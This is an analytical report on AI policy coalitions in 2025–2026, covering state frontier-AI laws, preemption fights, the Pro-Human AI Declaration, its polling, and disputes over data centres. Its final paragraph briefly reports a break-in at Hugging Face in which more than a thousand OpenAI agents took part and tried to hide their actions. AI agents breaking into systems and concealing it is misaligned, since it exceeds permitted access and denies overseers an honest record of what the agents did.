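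By September the alliance had turned to the White House's voluntary framework on AI security. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen groups had asked the White House to publish it. State regulation was still going ahead in November, when The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reported that New York had opened registration for the large developers its new law would cover.

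### What the disputed state laws require

The sponsors of the Obernolte-Trahan draft presented it mainly as a federal replacement for three state laws on the most advanced models. California's SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their frameworks for managing severe risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks but gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report an incident. The penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million.

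The Illinois law, SB 315, is similar and also takes effect at the start of 2027. The governor had not yet signed it when Demand Progress sent its June letter. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

The signatories of the June letter called such laws "intentionally harmonized, not conflicting", which is broadly fair. The deadlines differ and only Illinois requires audits, but a company could comply with all three laws by reporting within 72 hours and hiring an auditor. The signatories also complained that the federal draft would not force any company to make its product safe. That complaint largely applies to the state laws too, since they mostly require companies to say what they are doing and leave it to employees, auditors and the public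 to notice if it is not enough.

SB 53 had a wider range of supporters than SB 1047 had at the same stage. Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project sponsored it, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded support from civil society groups, unions, AI safety organisations and Anthropic. The Center for Digital Democracy, which works on privacy, joined other groups in urging Newsom to sign it (StateScoop's *Advocacy groups urge Newsom to sign California's AI bill*). Late amendments had also made the bill milder by cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removing contractors from the whistleblower protections and letting developers withhold from the public their risk assessments of models they use only internally.

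One amendment to SB 53 barred California's cities and counties from regulating frontier models. The bill's supporters therefore accepted a state preempting local law while they fought to keep Congress from preempting state law. This is consistent if they were defending particular protections, but not if they believed that the most local government should always decide.

The June letter also defends laws unrelated to catastrophe. Arkansas, Iowa, Kansas and Kentucky require a self-driving vehicle to be able to obey traffic laws and stop safely if its system fails. Tennessee's ELVIS Act and laws in California and Arkansas restrict AI copies of people. Artists' groups and road-safety campaigners can support these laws without a view on superintelligence.

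### How much the shared threat explains

The preemption letters fit this explanation well. Musicians cited a law on voices, whistleblower groups cited protections for whistleblowers, and civil rights groups cited laws on biased decisions, so each kept its own view of what is wrong with AI. If this explanation is right, a broad ban should also attract more opponents than a narrow one. Demand Progress gathered more than 250 signatories against preemption in the defence bill, but only about half as many against the Obernolte-Trahan draft. That comparison is suggestive at best, because a discussion draft is less urgent than a bill about to pass, and some groups may have tired of signing letters.

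Some signatories had no law of their own to protect. The environmental groups Greenpeace USA and 350.org signed both letters in 2025, although neither letter mentions an environmental law. They may have joined because they distrusted the technology companies, which was also Nunes's reason for supporting SB 1047. If so, a common opponent can bring in groups that the threat to state laws does not directly affect.

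SB 1047 shows that groups can also unite behind a proposed law, but this took more work. Its sponsors had to combine two sets of demands, persuade unions that catastrophe concerned them, and answer people who thought the bill was too strict, too weak or irrelevant. A coalition can oppose a ban without agreeing on anything else, but a bill's sponsors have to agree on whom it covers, what those companies must do and who can punish them. Most of the disagreements between AI's critics reappear in those details.

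### Europe's digital omnibus

European campaigners instead faced proposed changes to several existing laws, including the EU-wide AI Act. On 19 November 2025, the same day as the American letter on the defence bill, the European Commission proposed these changes in a package called the "digital omnibus", which it described as simplification. One part would have delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 until as late as December 2027, and later still for AI built into some regulated products. Another would have changed data protection law, partly to make it easier for companies to train AI on personal data.

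More than 120 civil society groups and trade unions protested against the plans before the Commission published them. Privacy groups such as the European Digital Rights network were defending data protection law, and unions wanted to keep rules on AI in the workplace. By putting both subjects into one package, the Commission gave privacy groups and unions a reason to campaign together, much as Congress had done with the moratorium.

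The critics opposed delays and exceptions to laws the Union had already made. Everyone involved accepted that the Union could regulate AI, so the dispute was not about which level of government may do so. The proposal also largely preserved the AI Act's duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, the part of the law closest to SB 53. European safety organisations therefore had less at stake than Encode did when Congress threatened every state AI law.

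## What each group asks for and the programme they signed

The groups that jointly opposed a federal ban on state AI laws ask governments for different things. Unions want a say in how employers use AI, civil rights organisations want people to be able to sue over biased systems, and safety organisations want to stop companies from building machines that nobody can control. Many of these groups still endorsed a common list of principles in March 2026, the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which includes some of each group's demands and omits others.

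### Unions and the power to bargain

The AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out labour's demands most fully, in eight priorities that the union federation adopted that October. The first is that employers should negotiate with unions before bringing AI into a workplace. If jobs disappear anyway, workers should get advance notice, income support and retraining. Employers would need workers' consent to collect data about them, and a person would have to review automated decisions. Workers could appeal against decisions about their pay, shifts, discipline or dismissal. The federation also wants unions involved in publicly funded AI research. It wants developers to pay writers, actors and other creative workers, and get their explicit consent, before training AI on their work.

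Workers would also have the right to override an AI system based on their professional judgement. If hospital software recommended sending a patient home, a nurse who thought the patient looked unwell could keep them in, and the hospital could not punish the nurse. This is a demand for human control of AI, but it relies on employment law rather than software design.

The federation uses both explanations of harm. It warns that surveillance systems can alert managers when someone says the word "union", and a more accurate system would do this better. It also cites the high error rates of AI systems, including large language models, as a reason for human review. That reason weakens as the systems improve, but the case for bargaining does not depend on error rates.

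In April 2026, 40 organisations sent Congress a letter that asked for much less. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) gives the text, and the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Joins 40 Groups Calling on Congress to Center Workers* (2026) dates it to 28 April. The signatories wanted minimum federal protections that states could exceed, with a "core focus" on workers' rights and livelihoods. They complained of an imbalance of power between employers and workers but did not mention collective bargaining. Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation signed, and the Future of Life Institute had added its name by 7 May. These safety organisations therefore supported workers in general but did not commit themselves to collective bargaining, the unions' main demand.

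### Suing without proof of intent

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 240 organisations, sent its *Civil Rights Letter to House Democratic AI Commission* on 16 July 2026. The letter concentrates on *disparate impact* liability, a rule that lets people sue over a practice that disadvantages a legally protected group, such as a racial minority, without proving that anyone meant to discriminate. The Trump administration is trying to abolish the rule. The signatories want Congress to write it into law and apply it to companies that develop or use AI.

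They argue that intentional discrimination by a machine is nearly impossible to prove. If the law required such proof, developers would have a reason not to find out what their systems do. The American health-care model that underestimated Black patients' needs is a good example of unintentional discrimination, since its developers had worried about bias but still produced a biased model.

The letter describes several ways a system can discriminate without anyone intending it. In "predictive policing", for example, software sends officers to an area, where they record more offences because more of them are looking. The software then treats the increase as a rise in crime and sends more officers. An engineer might correct the calculation, but somebody has to find the problem first, and city officials who are content with the results may not look for it.

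The signatories therefore want compulsory bias tests, including outside audits, for AI used in housing, jobs, credit, education, insurance, health care and public benefits. They also want limits on how much personal data companies collect and how long they keep it, a right for individuals to sue, and retraining for people whose jobs AI changes. People would have to be told when AI is used in decisions that alter their lives. Without this requirement, liability would do little, because people can't sue over a score if they don't know a model has scored them, as the Dutch parents' case shows.

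The AFL-CIO and Americans for Responsible Innovation both signed this letter, so support for bias testing extends beyond civil rights groups. The Future of Life Institute and Encode AI did not sign it.

### A plan that leaves the details to its members

The broad left had published its own programme, the People's AI Action Plan, a year earlier. The AI Now Institute announced it in July 2025 in response to the action plan that the Trump administration was about to release. More than 90 organisations backed the People's plan, including unions, consumer groups, civil rights organisations and environmental campaigns.

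The joint statement sets goals instead of proposing laws. It calls for good jobs, working public institutions, safe online spaces for children, relief from technology monopolies, and clean, affordable energy. The policies are supposed to come from the signatories' own work. The statement's most notable demand is that teachers, workers, health staff, parents and the communities most affected should decide where AI is used, and be able to rule out some kinds entirely. A safety test cannot replace this power to refuse, because a community may reject facial recognition even if it works perfectly.

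The statement does not mention superintelligence. Encode AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI are not listed as members, although all three have campaigned against preemption.

### A conditional ban on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute organised the safety movement's best-known demand, a statement that Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported on 22 October 2025. Its single sentence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 signatories.

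The first condition is technical and the second is political. A company that solved the control problem would still have to persuade the public, so the demand goes beyond the technical-failure framing. The institute's account of the statement, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), also lists threats to national security and the loss of jobs, freedoms, dignity and control before extinction.

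The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the proposal, said it was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. Much would depend on who decided that the conditions had been met, which the proposal does not specify. The prohibition would also be hard to apply in time, since a developer might not learn that a model was superintelligent until after training it.

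The institute's poll at the time found that 64 per cent of Americans thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable. Its president, Max Tegmark, went further, saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He apparently reached that figure by subtracting the 5 per cent who supported the status quo of unregulated development, so it would include people who wanted only mild rules or had no opinion.

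### Demands that share a name

Unions, civil rights groups and safety organisations all ask for liability, testing and disclosure. The superintelligence statement covers none of these three issues, so the safety organisations' demands on them in the table come from SB 1047 and SB 53, the California bills they sponsored.

| Demand | Unions | Civil rights groups | Safety organisations | Shared or particular |
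|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal liability | Large penalties for companies and employers that harm workers | Lawsuits over discriminatory results, whatever the intent | Lawsuits against developers whose negligence leads to catastrophe | Shared |
| Testing | Before and during use at work | Audits for bias, some by outsiders | Tests of the largest models for dangerous capabilities | Shared |
| Disclosure | What data employers collect and how AI influences their decisions | When AI helps make a decision about someone | Plans for managing severe risks, and serious incidents | Shared |
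| Bargaining over new technology | Yes | No | No | Unions |
| Payment for creative work used in training | Yes | No | No | Unions |
| Compulsory bias testing | Supported by signing the civil rights letter | Yes | Only Americans for Responsible Innovation signed | Mainly civil rights groups |
| Prohibition on superintelligence | No | No | Yes | Safety organisations |

The shared demands would apply to different events. The civil rights groups' version of liability would help older job applicants sue if software rejected them, a case SB 1047 would not have covered. SB 1047 might have applied if a model helped someone black out a city, where a disparate impact claim would be no use. A legislature that passed either kind of liability could say it had made AI companies accountable.

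Some proposals could serve several groups. An independent auditor with access to a model could test it for racial bias and check whether it would help with a cyberattack. The two tests would require different skills but the same legal right to inspect the model.

### How the declaration was written

The Future of Life Institute, whose 2023 letter called for a pause in AI development, brought the groups together. Nguyen (2026) reports in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that about 90 people met in a New Orleans hotel without knowing who else was coming. Participants told Nguyen that Tegmark had invited them. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what others said but not reveal who said it.

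Nguyen places the meeting in early January, but the published text, the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), dates it to 26–28 January.

The Future of Life Institute's web page for the event lists staff from unusually varied organisations, including the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the conservative Heritage Foundation, the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. According to the entry for Colin McGlynn, an adviser at Demand Progress, the group believes that everyone worried about AI is on the same side, whatever their reason, and that the tension between AI ethics and AI safety harms both.

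The institute invited nobody from the AI industry. This was a change from 2017, when it drew up 23 principles at a conference in Asilomar, California, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed them. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's futures programme, told Nguyen that the institute left companies out deliberately because their size and money had let their views dominate other events. Their absence also meant that nobody in the room would have to carry out the principles, which probably made agreement easier.

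NBC News' *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech* (2026) names the American Federation of Teachers, the Progressive Democrats of America and the Congress of Christian Leaders among the groups that drafted the declaration. The institute organised the process, which included several meetings before the one in New Orleans. Randi Weingarten, the teachers' union president, helped draft the declaration but could not attend the New Orleans meeting. The institute itself wrote the preamble, which describes a "race to replace" people at work, in relationships and in decision-making.

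Richardson's *Keep the Future Human*, an account by one of the participating organisations, describes a discussion that moved between the two explanations of harm. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the institute, opened by warning that self-improving systems would absorb power instead of giving it to their owners. Participants then discussed unions as a counterweight to AI companies, chatbots that imitate intimacy, and a few platforms that act like feudal lords by keeping the value of everyone else's data.

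According to Nguyen, 94 per cent of those present approved of even the least popular position. About five of the 90 people there disagreed. This is impressive for a meeting of evangelicals, socialists and Trump supporters, but one organisation had chosen the guests, so the figure cannot show how much AI's critics in general agree.

### What the 33 principles cover

The institute released the declaration on 4 March 2026. The published text has 33 principles: seven on keeping humans in charge, six on avoiding concentration of power, seven on protecting the human experience, six on human agency and liberty, and seven on the responsibility and accountability of AI companies. Hardin (2026) gives the same total in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, but Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) gives 34. The version on the web page for the New Orleans meeting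 lists the principle "Capability Honesty" under two headings, which would explain the difference.

| Group | Principles closest to its demands | Demands that no principle covers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety organisations | No Superintelligence Race; Off-Switch; No Reckless Architectures; Independent Oversight | None from the superintelligence statement |
| Unions | Shared Prosperity; Democratic Authority Over Major Transitions; No Liability Shield | Collective bargaining, notice of job losses, payment for creative work |
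| Privacy and civil rights groups | Data Rights and Privacy; Psychological Privacy; Failure Transparency | Bias testing, disparate impact liability |
| The broad left | No AI Monopolies; No Corporate Welfare; No Regulatory Capture | Clean and affordable energy, a community's right to refuse AI |

Safety organisations got more of what they asked for than any other group. The declaration repeats the October statement's prohibition on superintelligence, including both conditions. It also says developers must not design systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. Before anyone developed a system that might be hard to control, a body with authority to forbid the system would have to review it.

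Parents and religious groups also got much of what they wanted. Under one principle, companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment to a chatbot, and under another, AI should not supplant family, friendship or faith. Chatbots would have to be tested, as drugs are, for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts. The principle against legal personhood for AI suits people who think only humans can be persons, though it conflicts with some research on the welfare of AI systems.

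Unions and civil rights groups got less from the declaration. Its principles do not mention unions, bargaining, discrimination or bias. They list work among the areas where AI's role needs "democratic support", which could equally mean a vote in Congress or a negotiation with an employer. The liability principles cover defective products, false claims about what a system can do and poor safety controls. A court might treat a biased hiring system as defective, but the declaration does not say that an unequal result would be enough to make it so.

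The declaration comes closer than the institute's 2023 pause letter to what Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors wanted. It includes the labels on synthetic media, accountability for AI builders and action against concentrated power that they had asked for. It would also let people delete their personal data from training sets. But it would not require companies to publish what is in those sets, and it does not mention the workers who filter AI output.

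The principles are also vague about their scope. Depending on how strictly it is read, the principle against systems that "autonomously self-improve" might forbid much of the work AI companies already do, or permit almost any such work as long as an employee supervised it. Richardson reports that Aguirre cited Claude, Anthropic's model, as one that could already write and improve its own code. Joe Allen, who used to work for Steve Bannon's *War Room* programme, told Nguyen that participants had quickly agreed that AI alone should not control lethal weapons. The final list forbids AI control only of weapons of mass destruction, and otherwise relies on a general principle that humans should be able to override AI.

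### Agreement in spirit

Organisations could sign without accepting all this, because the published text commits them only to "the spirit of the following principles". Their signatures therefore do not show that the teachers' union wants criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm, or that an evangelical group wants stronger action against monopolies.

Two signatories put their reservations in writing. The Project Liberty Institute said that the provisions on liability and competition would "need elaboration" before they could become policy. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute published a supplementary statement, which the Future of Life Institute displays beneath the declaration on the declaration's website. The statement supports the "spirit" of the principles, rejects the idea that AI adoption is inevitable, and adds all eight of the AFL-CIO's priorities, including collective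 bargaining. No other signatory has endorsed it. The AFL-CIO itself did not sign the declaration. Nguyen's article at first listed it as a signatory, relying on information from the Future of Life Institute, and later carried a correction.

The wording also lets each signatory explain the danger in its own way. In the institute's press release, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies blamed a "transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". Ekō, an international campaign group that collects signatures from the public, blames billionaires such as Musk and Altman in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) for "treating the entire world as a laboratory". Aguirre objects to the race to replace people. A law requiring an off switch would suit all three, but they might disagree about one breaking up Google, which would reduce a company's power without making any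 model easier to control.

The signatories have found it easier to agree on a text than to share a political identity. Allen's group, Humans First, signed the declaration, and in March 2026 it held a meeting in a New York church hall for people from both left and right. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that exactly a month later it relaunched as a group of "grassroots conservatives" in favour of an America First policy on AI.

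### Who signed and who did not

More than 40 organisations backed the declaration at its release. By December its website listed 313 organisations and 908 individuals. The individuals include Yoshua Bengio, Bannon and the former national security adviser Susan Rice. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who went on to lead AI work at Microsoft, is also among them, although the industry was deliberately kept out of the drafting.

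The number of organisations is a poor measure of support. In April, the list published with the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) included the American Federation of Teachers and SAG-AFTRA, but also a travel website, a house builder and a German network that searches for extraterrestrial intelligence. Several names, such as the Transparency Coalition, appeared twice.

The April declaration's list did not include some of the best-known AI ethics organisations, such as the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded, and Data & Society, which studies technology's social effects. All four had joined the People's AI Action Plan. Only about ten of that plan's 88 named members were on the declaration's list, among them the teachers' union, Public Citizen, TechEquity and the Tech Oversight Project.

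The field had some signatories. Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute and has complained of "science-fiction scenarios" about AI, signed as an individual. So did the founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which also signed as an organisation.

Like the ethics organisations, the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the Heritage Foundation and the Center for AI Safety were missing from the April list of endorsers, although all four had staff on the guest list for New Orleans. A missing signature does not show that an organisation opposes the declaration, or even that anyone asked it to sign. But without these signatures, the declaration cannot count as a joint programme of AI ethics and AI safety in the way that the letters against preemption were joint protests.

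### What the poll measured

The institute surveyed 1,004 likely voters about the principles on 19 and 20 February 2026. Nguyen names Tavern Research as its partner. The company questioned people online and weighted the answers to match the electorate, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) gives a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points.

In the best-known result, 80 per cent preferred one general statement about AI, 10 per cent preferred an opposing one, and the rest were unsure. The preferred statement describes AI that serves people without replacing them and stays under human control. It also calls for limits on concentrated power, safeguards for children and relationships, strong privacy rights, and companies that answer for the harm they cause. In the other, AI progresses quickly without heavy rules, safety comes mainly from engineering and real-world testing, and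 markets decide what works. Trump voters favoured the first statement by 73 per cent to 14, and 89 per cent of Kamala Harris voters chose it.

Bundling so many ideas makes the result hard to interpret. Suppose each of the six ideas in the preferred statement mattered to a different 13 per cent of voters, who cared about nothing else on the list. The statement would win 78 per cent, though each idea mattered to only 13 per cent, and a legislator would be badly wrong to take the result as support for any one of them.

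Real opinion is not that fragmented, because the survey also offered narrower pairs.

| Subject of the pair | Chose more control or protection | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| The whole programme | 80% | 10% |
| Human control of AI | 77% | 11% |
| Children and relationships | 73% | 15% |
| Companies' responsibility for harm | 72% | 15% |
| Monopolies and sharing the benefits | 69% | 16% |

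The bundle did better than every narrower pair, by 3 to 11 points. Bundling therefore seems to have added a little to support that would mostly have existed without it. Nguyen reports the 80 and 69 per cent as support for the most and least popular *principles*, but both figures come from choices between pairs of statements.

The wording of the alternatives may have mattered more than the bundling. The preferred statements included protection for children and families, while the general alternative mentioned speed and markets but not cures for disease, cheaper services or competition with China. Respondents also did not have to choose between two kinds of regulation. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, most preferred measures for deploying AI safely to either an outright ban or no rules. The web version, *The AI Safety Majority*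 (2026), reports that compulsory safety and security standards beat every alternative offered. Together, the surveys are good evidence that voters want regulation, but weaker evidence that they want the declaration's version of it.

The February survey also asked people whether they agreed with individual principles. Agreement was highest, at 85 per cent, for the principle that humans should be able to understand, guide, limit and override AI, although the institute's press release gives the highest figure as 83 per cent. On prohibiting superintelligence until it is safe and has public support, 69 per cent agreed and 9 per cent disagreed. These figures are probably on the high side, because people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when a survey gives no argument against it. Some principles also combine several issues. A voter horrified by AI controlling nuclear weapons would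 probably endorse the whole principle on "reckless architectures", whatever they thought about software that improves itself.

Voters can agree that superintelligence should wait and still choose a candidate because of wages. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its possible worries about AI, behind job losses and the effect on human relationships. If safety organisations want the prohibition to become law, they may depend on allies whose members care more about the other principles, and those allies have promised to support it only in spirit.

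### The Pro-Human AI Coalition

A more permanent body followed on 15 September 2026, when Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026) announced a coalition drawn from technology, policy, research, investment, philanthropy and campaigning. Aguirre and Project Liberty's founder, Frank McCourt, are two of the coalition's five co-founders. A third, Tomicah Tillemann, had signed the declaration as president of the Project Liberty Institute and is now the coalition's chief executive.

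The Pro-Human AI Coalition says it wants AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair", and it has divided its work into five parts. Members will coordinate policy across American states, the federal government and other countries, and work with "middle powers", meaning countries other than the United States and China. They will develop campaign messages shown to move people from concern to action. They also plan to design a "pro-human AI stack", an alternative set of AI technologies that would be open and safe, and to create demand for it.

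This programme differs in kind from the declaration, which mostly lists things that companies must not do. Investors and technologists can contribute to an alternative product more easily than to a prohibition. The steering committee consists of the Future of Life Institute, Project Liberty, Ergo Impact, the philanthropic organisation Omidyar Network and the Quebec research institute Mila. Members outside the committee include Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Atlantic Council and the Center for AI and Digital Policy. No union, church or civil rights organisation sits on the committee, and none of the programme's five parts is specifically about bargaining rights, discrimination or a ban on superintelligence.

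## Where the coalitions divide: data centres, money and elections

The organisations behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration promised to support its spirit, but that promise is too vague to help a town decide whether to allow a data centre or a voter choose between two candidates. In 2026 AI's critics disagreed about such decisions, partly because some of them build data centres for a living and others take campaign money from an AI company.

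### A moratorium with many conditions

On 25 March 2026 two leading progressives, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, announced a bill to stop the construction of AI data centres across the United States. The draft text, Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), opens with findings that give the reasons for the bill, most of which quote technology executives. Amodei predicts that AI could displace "half of all entry-level white collar jobs", and Larry Ellison expects constant surveillance under which "citizens will be on their best behavior". Hinton gives a "10 to 20 percent chance" that AI will wipe us out. The findings also mention that Mark Zuckerberg is building a data centre in Louisiana that will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans, and they cite the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 statement on superintelligence.

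The AI Now Institute treats predictions like these as advertising for the companies, but Sanders treats them as admissions, so he can draw on them in the bill without trusting the executives who made them.

No company could build or upgrade an AI data centre until Congress had passed laws that met all the conditions below and expressly ended the ban.

| Kind of demand | What the laws would have to ensure |
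|---|---|
| Safety and civil rights | The government approves AI products before release, so that they are "safe and effective" and do not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity" |
| Labour | Policies prevent AI from displacing workers, the public shares in AI companies' wealth, and new data centres create union jobs at prevailing wages |
| Environment and local control | New data centres do not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies, and the communities affected can reject them |

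The bill therefore includes affordable energy and a community's right to refuse, two demands of the broad left that the declaration omitted. It also makes the groups depend on one another. If Congress set up a system for approving AI products but did nothing about electricity costs, construction would stay frozen, and safety campaigners would have a reason to care about those costs.

In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, Ocasio-Cortez blames the lack of federal law for deepfakes, rising electricity bills and the surveillance of Americans by immigration officers. The office calls the bill a "reasonable pause" in AI development. That overstates its effect, because companies could keep training models in their existing data centres. The bill's ban on construction would limit the computing power they could add in the United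 States. The bill would also ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, to stop companies from building there instead.

The bill had little chance while Republicans controlled Congress and the White House. In Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*, Kai Williams quotes a forecaster who put its chances at "less than zero". Williams saw the bill's value as a rallying point, because it would give local campaigners an immediate halt and everyone else something to bargain with.

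### The unions that want the work

Two weeks before the announcement, OpenAI had formed a partnership with North America's Building Trades Unions, a federation of construction unions. According to Axios' *OpenAI bets on union labor to scale AI infrastructure* (2026), the deal was meant to support union jobs and expand apprenticeships on data centre projects. Sanders's bill also promises both, but only after a halt of unknown length, so construction workers who could get them from OpenAI straight away had little reason to wait for Congress.

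The building trades became some of the industry's most useful allies. Associated Press (2026) reported in May that they were helping it counter local opposition and hostile bills, and repeating the argument that America is in a race with China. Plautz (2026), in *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*, found unions supporting data centres in state capitals from California to New Jersey.

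In September several of these unions joined OpenAI, the investment firms Blackstone and SoftBank, and the data centre operator QTS in the American Infrastructure Alliance, which hopes to prevent moratoriums. Nichols (2026), in *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight*, lists the electricians, plumbers, sheet metal workers, insulators and ironworkers among its members and says the alliance will start with campaigns in seven states. "Blanket bans on necessary infrastructure projects would set back our economy," said Kenneth Cooper, the electricians' president. The alliance offers to help state and local officials write standards for data centres instead. California's ironworkers had supported SB 1047, the state's bill on catastrophic risk, in 2024. The two positions are consistent, since the bill restricted what developers could do with the largest models and did not block construction.

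Other unions have more to fear from the AI that data centres run. The Teamsters, who represent drivers, want to keep autonomous lorries and robotaxis off the roads unless a human "safety operator" is on board. The AFL-CIO is asking state legislatures to restrict AI that monitors workers or makes health care decisions without human oversight. Bomey (2026), in *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off*, quotes Arthur Wheaton, a labour scholar at Cornell, on why unions will not all agree: "One loses, the other might gain."

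The AFL-CIO has to hold both kinds of union together. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) describes the building trades federation as one of the AFL-CIO's largest members. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) reports that leaders of the AFL-CIO's 65 affiliated unions called for significant regulation of AI at its June convention, but also saw data centres as a source of union work. The AFL-CIO can campaign for bargaining rights without dividing its members, since electricians and nurses both want them, but taking a position on the moratorium would force it to choose between the two kinds of union.

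Some writers on the left want the labour movement to choose a side. In an article republished as Portside's *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026), the labour organiser Stephen Lerner urged unions to oppose data centres without delay. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) suggests a compromise. Because the public dislikes data centres, AI companies need the building trades more than usual, and the unions could use this to demand better safety, job protection and a share of the profits. This would be a good bargain for construction workers, but whether office workers and drivers gained anything would depend on whether the electricians were willing to delay their own projects for them.

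### The argument about water

Opponents of data centres often say that the facilities use too much water. When hundreds of people attended a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, in September 2025 to oppose a data centre reportedly meant for Meta, nearly two-thirds of the speakers mentioned water. A national analysis by the climate news site Heatmap found that water was the reason cited most often in press reports of local opposition.

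Some AI safety advocates think the complaint is greatly exaggerated. Williams agrees, writing that data centres use little water compared with factories, farms or leisure, but gives no figures. A national comparison would not settle the matter for a particular town, because a data centre that used a negligible share of the country's water could still strain a small town's supply in a dry year. How much it used would depend partly on how it cooled its machines. Judging the complaint in Howell would require knowing how much water the proposed site would use and how much the township could spare.

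The dispute over water matters less to Sanders's bill than to local campaigns. None of the bill's conditions mentions water, although one forbids harm to the environment. The bill would also require the Department of Energy to publish each data centre's water use every quarter, which would give both sides figures to cite.

The complaint about electricity has a firmer basis. Williams accepts that data centres use a lot of electricity and that utilities sometimes pass the cost of upgrading the grid on to all their customers. So a safety campaigner who doubts the argument about water can still support a neighbour's objection to higher bills. But at a meeting like Howell's, the campaigner would have to either contradict most of the people there about water or let a claim they thought was false help their cause.

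Local campaigners and safety advocates also want different results. Howell adopted a six-month moratorium, and the developer later withdrew the project, which was a complete success for the neighbours. Another developer withdrew a proposal in Matthews, North Carolina, then put forward a similar one about a hundred miles away. Someone worried about superintelligence gains at most some delay from such a move.

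Delays can add up, though. Gage cites an estimate that opponents blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. The AI Populists see slowing construction as a way to force a wider debate about power, but even some of them think the fight over data centres is the wrong one to tie to AI regulation.

### Whether AI is overhyped

Safety campaigners are alarmed because AI is improving quickly. Some critics on the left think companies exaggerate how fast it is improving, so to them this alarm seems to help the companies sell it. Brian Merchant, whose newsletter *Blood in the Machine* covers technology and labour, told Williams that Sanders's remarks on existential risk were "alienating among certain people on the labor left". Merchant said many people in the labour movement see AI less as something new than as the latest form of automation or surveillance.

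A union could accept the safety movement's account of how fast AI is improving without changing any of its demands, since more capable systems give employers more ways to replace or monitor staff. It might still object to the movement's emphasis on extinction, because members who come to a meeting about redundancies may not want to hear about it.

The two sides have also protested together. On 28 February 2026, the campaign group Pause AI and a left-leaning group called Pull the Plug organised a demonstration in Britain. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who attended out of concern about existential risk, complained of "a sort of generic lefty anti-big-tech thing" and thought most of the speeches "frankly dumb". Hazelden favoured alliances on shared interests but felt that the other group was not cooperating. This is one participant's account, and someone from Pull the Plug might have disliked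 the speeches about extinction just as much.

The organisers of "Stop the AI Race", a protest in San Francisco on 21 March, avoided this problem by asking for less. They demanded that each company commit to pausing if all the others did too. Michaël Trazzi, the head organiser, told Williams that the aim was to make a demand that staff and leaders at AI companies could support, rather than to hold the largest possible protest against AI. Speakers also talked about chatbots encouraging teenagers to kill themselves, but most of the people Williams met were worried about AI taking over the world. About 200 people came. Williams calls it the largest AI safety protest in American history, but the planning meeting in Howell, a township of about 8,000 people, had drawn hundreds.

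Sanders moved closer to the safety campaigners in September by proposing another bill, co-sponsored by Representative Greg Casar. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that the bill would immediately pause advanced AI development, permanently ban superintelligence, and direct the government to work with other countries to prevent it anywhere. The full text was not yet public. Sanders cited the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents took part and tried to hide their actions. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released a model called Astra that its president, Greg Brockman, said might qualify as AGI.

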